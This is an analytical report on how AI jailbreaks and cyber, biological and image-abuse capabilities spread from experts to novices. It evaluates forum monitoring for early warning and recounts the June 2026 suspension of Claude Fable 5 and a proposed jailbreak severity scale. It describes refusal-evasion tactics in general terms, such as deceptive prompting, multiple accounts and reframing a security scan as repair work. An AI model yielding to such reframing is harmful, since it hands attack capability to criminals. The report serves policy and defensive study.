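The delay gives society a limited time to prepare, called the adaptation buffer. For misuse by novices, the buffer lasts roughly T. It is shorter for threats from experts, who don't have to wait for someone to package the capability. Defenders can get a longer head start if the developer gives them access to the model before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Limited access also kept most criminals from looking for a jailbreak, because they couldn't reach the model.

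GLM-5.3 ended that head start. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, so s may be close to zero for exploit building. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, never refused during ten exploit-building tasks.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish some fixes in its source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A five-month head start is therefore worth much less if updates take weeks to reach users.

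The performance effect helps defenders somewhat even after a capability has spread. By October, the best closed models had reached 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, well above GLM-5.3. A large software company can use them to search its own code, but a small hospital with old, unmaintained equipment probably can't benefit in the same way.

A column published by Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". The prediction is plausible, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already performs about as well in AISI's simulations, and if Epoch AI's one-year estimate still holds, a home computer could run a similar model around the middle of 2027. Even if criminals eventually get such models, a developer or government can still delay them by several months, which is useful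 if defenders use the time.

### Do violent groups learn these methods?

The most detailed evidence comes from *'God has helped us, and so will AI'*, a 2026 report on the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members described using most of the leading chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons, design explosive devices and review operations afterwards.

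Former members told Juelich that foreign trainers from Islamic State had supplied laptops, encrypted internet connections and online accounts, ADF Magazine reports. The trainers also taught them how to word requests so that the models wouldn't refuse. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* dates the first such training by Islamic State to 2023. Boko Haram's factions now have AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. Juelich infers that other Islamic State affiliates have probably had similar training, because the organisation shares technical skills across its network.

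This is good evidence that organised groups want these methods and teach them. Former members of rival factions gave similar accounts, and a group would be unlikely to set up permanent teams for something it found useless. It is weaker evidence of how much the methods help, because the interviewees were recalling past events and nobody can compare the same attacks with and without AI. The group also had other sources of advice, including the internet and foreign and local expertise, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

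The Nigerian case doesn't fit the two-route model well. The trainers went directly to the group, so its members didn't have to wait for a jailbreak to reach a website or be packaged. If finding a method takes 30 days and teaching it takes 10 (invented figures), the group has it on day 40, less than half the 83 days in the first example. Trained people can also adapt when a developer blocks one method. Some may hardly need a jailbreak. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists deceptive prompting and using several accounts among their techniques, and a false but harmless-sounding reason may be enough to get an answer about repairing a vehicle.

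However, leaders choose these users because they trust them, have them trained and supervise their work, so they aren't novices working alone. Small Wars Journal says the restrictions are a way to keep control, but the years of training also suggest that the skill takes effort to teach. T is the wrong measure for a group like this, because it can have expert help long before a lone beginner does.

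People who doubt that AI will cause much more violence argue that information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and the wish to do harm, and few people have all of these. This argument is more reassuring for some kinds of harm than for others.

### Cyberattacks

Materials hardly matter for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Skill matters more, but AI agents increasingly supply it by testing and correcting their own programs. This makes the two-route model most useful for understanding cyberattacks.

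An exploit is only part of an attack. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses the Firefox study as an example. The exploit could take files from a visitor's computer, but the attacker would first have to set up a website and attract visitors. To make money, they would then have to find something valuable in the files and sell it or demand a ransom. Many beginners on the criminal forums fail at these ordinary business tasks. Simulated networks also make attacks look easier than they are. AISI's, for example, had no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

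Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of greater harm. Later in October, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert still largely held his view, but admitted he was nervous about it.

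The disclosures aren't enough to show whether people without expertise now have this capability, because defenders using the same models would also produce a wave of disclosures. Each disclosure also leads to a repair as well as a risk. A rise in successful attacks by people with no previous record of hacking would be better evidence. Hughes and colleagues found no sign of such a rise on forums up to July 2026, but their study ended before GLM-5.3 came out.

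### Biological weapons

The case for doubting that novices will quickly gain dangerous capabilities is strongest in biology. A novice who gets a correct answer from a model still lacks the materials, the equipment and the ability to do delicate laboratory work. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill large numbers of people, but its biological attacks failed, though it killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent in 1995.

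For biology, the open-weight route probably comes first, because the best closed models have their strictest classifiers on this subject. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports, citing the nonprofit SaferAI, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the ones it was given. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave. A novice might not notice a serious mistake, and an experiment can take weeks to reveal one. The cyber lags don't carry over to biology, so L is much less certain.

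Other obstacles lower the danger, but information still matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 20% chance of getting sound advice, a 10% chance of obtaining what it needs and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. If these chances are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of sound advice to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.4%, which is still low but four times as high as before. The increase would be larger if the model also helped the group correct its laboratory mistakes.

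For biology, T measures when advice becomes available. Building a weapon would take much longer, if it happened at all. Delaying the advice by a few months may matter less than controlling materials, because those controls still work after the delay ends. People's intentions are only partly reassuring. Some of the former Boko Haram members were unequivocally willing to use chemical or biological weapons, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, although being willing to use them is very different from having a plan to do so.

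### Sexual images of real people

Novices can already make abusive images with the add-ons that people share for open image models, or pay someone else a small amount to make them.

The objection about materials and skill fails almost completely for fake nudes. Intent is only a weak limit, because far more people are willing to make a fake nude of a classmate or a celebrity than to attack a hospital. A better closed model changes little for these users, because they don't need the best image quality to humiliate someone.

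The performance effect still matters in that each better open model makes the fakes more realistic. Add-ons can follow quickly, as they did when Flux came out in August 2024. Developers of image models therefore can't count on having months to prepare after a release, and have to decide before publishing a model what it should be unable to draw.

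## Can monitoring these markets give early warning?

Defenders may have a few months before a new capability reaches people without expertise, though for fake nudes they may have hardly any time. They could use that time better if they knew which capability was about to spread. Much of the trade is visible to outsiders, so security companies already monitor the forums on behalf of their customers, and researchers have tried to automate the monitoring.

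### What a useful warning needs

A warning has to arrive early enough for someone to check it and act on it:

time to spare = lead time − time to confirm − time to respond

In Shen and colleagues' data from 2023, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to spread from chat groups to websites. Suppose an observer needs two days to confirm that a jailbreak works, and the developer needs five more to block it (both figures are invented). If the observer notices the jailbreak on the day it appears in a chat group, the developer can block it 16 days before it would reach a website. If the observer first notices it when it reaches the website, visitors can use it for a week. Noticing it then is too late for early warning, but may still shorten the time visitors can use it.

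The system also needs high recall, the share of real cases that set off an alarm, and high precision, the share of alarms that are right. Making a system more sensitive usually improves recall and speed but lowers precision. How much precision is enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Nine false alarms out of ten may be acceptable if an engineer only has to spend an hour testing a prompt each time, but not if each alarm could lead a government to suspend a model.

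### Signals to watch

| Signal | What it might come before | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New listings | Sales of a jailbreak or packaged service | Advertisements often outlive the product |
| Prices | A change in how easily people can get a jailbreak | A low price can mean a weak model or quick repairs |
| Requests | Somebody making what people asked for | Wanting something doesn't make it possible |
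| Downloads and votes | Wider use | People can inflate them, and they build up slowly |
| Repackaging | Use by novices | A seller may only have changed the name |
| Application code | A simple interface that novices can install | The number of applications can grow for other reasons |
| Forum claims | Any of the above | Many are boasts or scams |

Requests can give the earliest warning, because people often ask for something before anyone has made it. On Civitai, 84% of the public requests in Ghosh and colleagues' study ended in an award, so requests were a fairly good guide to what somebody would soon make. Requests for jailbreaks of leading models are less informative, because somebody always wants one.

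Repackaging and application code appear later but are stronger evidence that a prompt works, since few people would build an application around one that fails. By then, though, novices have the capability or are about to get it. 10a Labs, for example, counted applications that people could already install.

### What PrompTrend measured

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt at a monitoring system. From January to May 2025, its software checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and specialist security forums every hour. It searched for 127 terms related to weaknesses in models, and a language model was then used to filter the posts for relevance. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts. Discord supplied 85 of them (42.9%), Reddit 62, GitHub 36 and the security forums 15. X isn't listed as the source of any.

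At one point the paper calls the Discord prompts "first-seen" there, but the figure only records where the software collected each prompt. The researchers took a single snapshot and left tracking over time for later work. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical. The study therefore doesn't measure lead time, and Shen and colleagues' figures from 2023 remain better evidence of how jailbreaks spread.

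Gasmi and colleagues tested whether the prompts worked by rewriting each one in 71 ways, for example by translating or reformatting it, and sending every version to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That makes 639 tests per prompt and 126,522 in total. The success rate was 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for the security forums and 1.3% for GitHub.

These rates are shares of tests, so they don't show what share of the posts contained a working jailbreak, which someone running a monitor would want to know. A prompt that jailbroke all nine models in one of its 71 versions would score 9/639, or 1.4%, although it would be a serious problem for both companies. A group of 50 prompts in which one always worked and the other 49 never did would score 2%. Some of the rewriting may also have disabled prompts that worked as posted.

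The system gave each prompt a risk score from 0 to 100, weighting potential harm, sophistication and popularity equally. The highest score was 47, below the high-risk band, which covers scores above 66. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that truly severe threats are rare in public forums. That is plausible, but the system might also score severe threats too low. A jailbreak posted an hour ago won't yet be popular, so its score will be lowest when a warning would be most useful.

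The score had some connection with success, since prompts in the moderate band succeeded in 16.9% of tests and those in the low band in 11.3%. But both figures are several times the overall rate of 2.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also moved the boundaries between the bands after noticing that the highest-scoring prompts succeeded less often than those just below them. The score needs to be tested on new prompts before anyone relies on it.

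It is also unclear how much material the system would produce in regular use. The paper describes filtering 2.1 million posts a day down to 43,000 candidates and then 2,800 distinct weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with 198 prompts in five months.

### Detectors go out of date

An automatic monitor has to recognise jailbreaks whose style keeps changing. Piet and colleagues tested detectors on data from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained a detector every week on its own labels for new prompts. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. It needed no hand-labelled prompts after the first month.

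Retraining the detector worked because the new jailbreaks resembled the old ones. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two machine-generated types that were missing from its training data. A detector like this is therefore weakest against novel jailbreaks, for which early warning matters most.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the accompanying request and combines it with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers cover at least five categories of harm, it raises an alarm. The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. On the two unfamiliar types of attack, it caught 51% and 79%.

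The study can't show whether user votes give early warning. The researchers simulated which jailbreaks people would try, treating the day a jailbreak's net votes peaked as the day it appeared and ignoring its earlier votes. This was reasonable for testing detectors, but it discarded the period when rising votes might have warned of wider use. Someone could still use the study's 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat to check whether a jailbreak's votes rose suddenly before it appeared on other sites.

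### Why most alarms would be false

When few posts reveal a dangerous new capability, even a test with a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one post in 1,000 reveals such a capability, and that a test catches 90% of these posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 posts, the test would catch 0.9 real cases on average and wrongly flag about 50 others. Only about 2% of its roughly 51 alarms would be correct.

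Analysts can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct by testing each flagged prompt on the model. Suppose their test is as accurate as Piet and colleagues' second method, which catches 95.9% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. It would reduce the real cases flagged from 0.9 to 0.86 and the false alarms from 50 to 0.5, so about 63% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

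The result depends heavily on how rare real cases are. The table shows the result for 100,000 posts if real cases are as common as in the example, and if they are 100 times rarer.

| | One real case in 1,000 posts | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| Real cases left after the check | 86 | 0.86 |
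| False alarms left after the check | 50 | 50 |
| Share of remaining alarms that are right | 63% | 1.7% |

The second column is probably closer to the truth for the most serious capabilities. Even after trying every prompt, analysts would have to investigate about 59 alarms for each real case.

The calculation also overstates how well the check works. Trying a prompt shows whether it gets past the safeguards, but not whether the answer offers any capability gain. Suppose ten of the 50 false alarms in the first example are working jailbreaks whose answers anyone could find with a search engine. Nearly all of them would pass the check, and the share of correct alarms would drop from 63% to about 8%. So analysts also have to compare each answer with what other tools can do. In biology, this takes an expert, and the test may produce dangerous text.

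A failed check isn't conclusive either. The developer may have blocked the jailbreak since somebody posted it, or it may work only once in 20 attempts. Repeating the test catches more of the jailbreaks that work only occasionally, but leaves less time to respond.

### How well do forecasts of software attacks work?

Defenders of ordinary software have worked on a similar problem for much longer. They learn of tens of thousands of flaws every year, but attackers use only a small fraction of them. If defenders could accurately forecast which ones, they would know which to repair first.

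Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, tried to make this forecast from a year of Twitter posts. They found evidence of real attacks on only 1.3% of the 5,865 flaws they followed. At their chosen setting, the typical alarm came two days before the security company Symantec had a signature (a pattern for recognising the attack) or saw one triggered. In about a fifth of cases, early warning was impossible because the first tweet came after the signature.

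The system identified Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, as a target within three hours of the first tweet about it. Lowering its precision to about 25% cut that to ten minutes. Attack traffic appeared 21 hours after the flaw became public, so either setting would have been fast enough for somebody ready to act that day.

Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) showed in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* that such results can be fragile. Some earlier studies had tested their systems on equal numbers of exploited and unexploited flaws, or trained them on data from after the events they were predicting. Some had also counted flaws that already had a public exploit, so there was nothing left to predict. When Bullough and colleagues corrected these problems, their system's score on a combined measure of precision and recall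 fell from 83% to 4%. Looking up existing exploits would have identified 59% of the exploited flaws in their full test set. They also found that tweets predicted exploitation no better than the official descriptions of the flaws.

They were predicting whether somebody would publish an exploit, while Sabottke and colleagues were predicting real attacks, so the results don't directly disprove the two-day lead. But Sabottke and colleagues also mixed earlier and later data in most of their tests, so their accuracy figures are probably too high.

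Criminal forums have been hard to use for forecasting too. *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (2019) examined one Microsoft flaw from 2017 that led to real attacks. Forum discussion of it began the day after Microsoft released the patch, and most of it was from people trying to get the exploit to run. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) reports precision and recall above 99% for software that sorts forum threads about known flaws into demonstrations of an exploit, tools ready for use and actual attacks. The software could save analysts a lot of reading, but classifying a thread is much easier than predicting what will happen next.

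The most widely used forecast is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free daily score for every published flaw. It estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes the fourth, from March 2025.

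| System | What it predicted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabottke and colleagues, 2015 | Real attacks, from tweets and public databases | 45% | Not given for this setting |
| Bullough and colleagues, 2017 | New public exploits, in the most realistic test | 17% | 2.7% |
| Dark-web study, 2019 | Attacks using one flaw over 20 days | 26% | 60% |
| EPSS, third version | Attempted attacks in the next 30 days | 78.5% | 67.8% |
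| EPSS, fourth version | The same, with broader records of attacks | 47% | About 75% |

EPSS saves defenders a lot of work. With the fourth version, they could cover about three-quarters of the flaws under attack by repairing 6% of all flaws. They would have to repair 50.7% to do equally well by fixing everything with a high severity rating. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further improvement in June 2026, from 0.514 to 0.633 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025. These are the developer's own figures, since Empirical Security develops EPSS.

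But a system can be good at ranking which flaws to fix first and still be poor at predicting the first attack on a flaw. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, out of about 12,200 they had targeted since mid-2016. Many of the 8,000 had probably been attacked before, and it is relatively easy to predict that such attacks will continue. Published exploit code contributed most to the scores in the third version of EPSS, and only three of that version's 1,477 inputs came from social media. Netzer (2026) argues in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, using recent US government listings of exploited flaws, that the score is not an early warning signal. That analysis comes from a security vendor, but NIST, the US standards agency, also says in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) that EPSS has known inaccuracies.

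EPSS has two advantages that a jailbreak monitor would lack. Each flaw has a public catalogue number, which lets software connect a tweet, a piece of exploit code and an attack. Large networks of sensors also record attempted attacks, so its predictions can be checked and improved. Jailbreaks have no shared catalogue, and mostly only the developers can see who is using them. It will therefore be hard for a forum-based monitor to match even the modest results in the table.

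### Lessons from new drugs

Health agencies face a similar problem with new synthetic drugs, which online shops may offer before hospitals see the first poisonings. The European Union has run an early warning system for them since 1997. When an unfamiliar product appears in a shop, investigators can order a sample and have a laboratory identify it, much as analysts can test a jailbreak on a model.

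The comparison is less encouraging for jailbreaks posted in public. A new drug listing can appear well before widespread use because each parcel takes days to arrive and reaches one customer, whereas a posted jailbreak reaches all its readers at once. Packaged services are more like drug shops, because an investigator can buy access while the seller still has few customers. The purchase may fail, though, as happened with about three in ten purchases by Lin and colleagues.

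### A test in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A day later, a member of a criminal forum claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on security topics, and posted a demonstration and the full jailbreak. The claim appears in *Flash Report* by ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence. On June 12, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered restrictions on access, which led to the model's suspension. The forum post came two days before this announcement, so monitoring the forum might have given early warning.

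But ZeroFox doesn't say that anyone tested the jailbreak. The claim was about defeating the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Fable 5 also had separate classifiers, which a trick aimed at the system prompt might not defeat. The timing is also weak evidence of early warning, because the report uses material gathered up to June 16, four days after Anthropic's announcement, though paying customers may have heard earlier. The finding that prompted the government to act came privately from researchers at Amazon, so nobody could have learned of it by reading the forum.

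Claims like this are also too common to be strong evidence of a serious jailbreak. Another person had claimed on June 8 to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models. As an invented example, suppose someone claims to have broken a new model after 95% of releases where a serious jailbreak exists and 90% of releases where none does. An observer who thought the chance of a serious jailbreak was 50% should raise it only to 51% after seeing a claim.

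The posted file was far more useful than the claim, because Anthropic or an outside tester could have tried it the same day. If it worked, Anthropic would have learned of a public jailbreak within a day of release and could have started fixing it. That warning would have been useful even if the file had nothing to do with the suspension. ZeroFox found no offers of Fable 5 jailbreaks on Telegram, so a monitor that only tracked sales there would have missed the file.

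### Objections and replies

The most serious jailbreaks may never appear where monitors can see them. Gasmi and colleagues suspect that sophisticated attacks stay in criminal forums or state-sponsored programmes, and Boko Haram's members learned their methods directly from foreign trainers. Monitoring is more promising for novices, who need somebody to publish or sell a method where they can find it. A lack of activity on a forum is therefore some reassurance about novices but very little about experts.

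People can also flood a monitor with false claims, to sell something or to waste its operators' time. Sabottke and colleagues simulated attackers who knew how their system worked. The attackers could cut the system's precision to about 20% by sending 300,000 fake tweets from realistic-looking accounts. Random noise did much less damage. Buying 15,000 basic accounts would have cost less than $300 in 2015, though making them look realistic would have cost more.

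One defence is to listen only to people who have been right before. Sabottke and colleagues found that using only the most informative fifth of users kept their system's precision about the same. This would work less well for jailbreaks, because 79% of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' study shared only one jailbreak and so had no record to judge. Testing the prompts is a better defence, since a fake jailbreak fails no matter how many accounts recommend it, but a flood of fakes would still take up analysts' time.

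Sellers who know about the monitoring can change their vocabulary or move to private groups. After Civitai banned models of real people, copies reappeared elsewhere under generic names. Bullough and colleagues point out that a forecast can become less accurate when attackers respond to it, but add that pushing attackers towards less attractive options still helps defenders. Similarly, a seller who hides from monitors becomes harder for customers to find. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had manipulated EPSS, but EPSS draws on many sources, and a monitor that relied on a few forums would be easier to fool.

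A public alert can advertise the jailbreak it warns about. ZeroFox's report identifies the people making the claims and a channel where one of them offered jailbreaks, so a reader could use it to start looking for them. A monitor can avoid this by sending the details to the developer and publishing only the affected model and the general type of harm. Outsiders then can't check individual alerts, but the monitor could regularly publish how many were correct.

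Monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Many members of these communities write fiction, test software or enjoy the puzzle. In the first base-rate example, about 50 of every 51 flagged posts contain nothing dangerous and new, and giving the posters' names to the police would harm them. A monitor can reduce this risk by testing prompts instead of profiling people, and by deleting prompts that fail the test. Gasmi and colleagues replaced their sources' identities with codes.

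These precautions are more convincing for public websites than for closed groups, whose members don't expect outsiders to read their messages. But closed groups can give the earliest warnings, so a monitor that stays out of them for good reasons will have to accept later ones. In Shen and colleagues' study, one set of related jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites.

### Would other methods give better warning?

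Developers can look for misuse in their own records, which show jailbreaks in use even when nobody has posted them. Piet and colleagues designed their second method for this purpose. It could detect three-quarters of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers but escaped their retrained detector. But each developer sees only its own service, and none can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Scanning every customer's conversations is also more intrusive than reading a public forum.

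Bounties can alert a developer to a jailbreak before criminals have it, although their confidentiality terms may keep other developers from learning about it. Direct testing can start earlier, before a model's release. A successful test shows that somebody could break the model, and repeated tests can show whether the cost of breaking it is falling. Testing doesn't show whether anyone outside the laboratory has broken it.

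For open-weight models, the release dates of closed models may give the best warning. In cyber, open-weight models have recently matched the closed leaders after about four to seven months, so defenders can estimate when a new capability will become available for download. A developer may also give some notice by announcing a delay before it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Forum posts rarely give this much warning, and the estimate doesn't require reading anyone's private messages.

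Watching the markets can still show what people are adopting, which these methods don't show. For example, it can reveal which altered models developers build applications on, or whether beginners have started to report success. It can also give testers ideas, as it did for Timm and colleagues' leaderboard, and testers can use those ideas without having to decide which posts deserve an alarm.

To test early warning fairly, a monitor would have to record and date each alert before anyone knew the outcome. Developers and government testers would separately record the serious jailbreaks they learned about in other ways, so that the trial also counted those the monitor missed. The monitor should also have to predict jailbreaks better than a simple rule, such as assuming that someone will jailbreak every new model within a week.

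Serious cases are so rare that even this trial would be imprecise. If the monitor caught six of ten such cases in a year, its true recall could be between about 26% and 88%. A more precise estimate would require several developers to pool their records, or a trial lasting years, during which the models and forums would change.

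## What happens once a serious jailbreak is reported?

People have to judge how serious a reported jailbreak is before they can respond sensibly. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Claude Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone something close to Mythos 5.

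On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report from its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and that the NSA concluded the safeguards could be removed.

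An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

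The two sides describe that day differently. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak. He wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or pull the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government had given no sign before the warning that it saw a threat to national security.

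The government and Anthropic also disagree about the release itself. Officials accused Anthropic of ignoring a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about its plans several times and nobody had objected. Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it is hard to say who behaved unreasonably, though the technical dispute is easier to judge.

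### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were few, minor and already known.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the government, to examine Amazon's report. She found that Fable 5 had refused to check some code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). An attacker could use the repairs to work out where the flaws were. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift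 the controls. Her review didn't calm the dispute. An unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made things worse.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and the open letter named several of the same models. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave people almost no capability that they couldn't get from other models.

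The administration's concern went beyond what Amazon's researchers had obtained. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. If the jailbreak had unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart, such as combining several flaws into one attack, a comparison with weaker models would not have addressed that concern. Kahn's account of Moussouris' review suggests that the jailbreak did not unlock those abilities, and no public evidence seems to show otherwise.

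The government's testers didn't all sound equally alarmed. Anthropic said that CAISI tested both its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is consistent with the NSA's reported finding, since very strong safeguards can still have a gap. Anthropic disclosed at the launch of Fable 5 that AISI had also found a jailbreak for the model, although the company maintained that no tester had found a universal one.

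### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The fix seems to work better than she predicted, but Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

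On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Some agencies had also decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, in exchange, to find and deal with security risks itself, tell the government about malicious activity and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic more specifically says that, for models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the repairs, and provide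 computing power for government research.

One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports a mathematical result that gives this argument some support. In June 2026, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, proved that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. No developer could therefore comply with a rule that its model must have no jailbreaks, though a government can reasonably require a developer to fix a particular one.

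### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If each were five times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

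A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and types of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
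- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which raters can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows why this exception matters. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have had a high capability gain. If it found nothing else, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have kept the total down. But raters could have raised the level, because the draft lists new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software as a reason to do so. Today the gain would be zero, which ends the scoring, so the jailbreak would be CJS-0 even if it were public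 and worked on the first try.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0 or not much higher. Anthropic had argued for that conclusion before it published the scale, so outsiders have good reason to examine the rules. This rule seems sensible, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only provides what other tools already offer. Oddly, though, when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the well-defended model are rated less severe, even though its developer has done nothing to improve it.

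The last two axes largely measure how far know-how has spread. Publishing a technique makes it more discoverable, and packaging it makes it easier to weaponize. The table follows an imaginary jailbreak. Its scores are invented and assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Stage | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester keeps it private | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
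| Someone publishes the technique | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| A seller packages it | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Free tools can do the same | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

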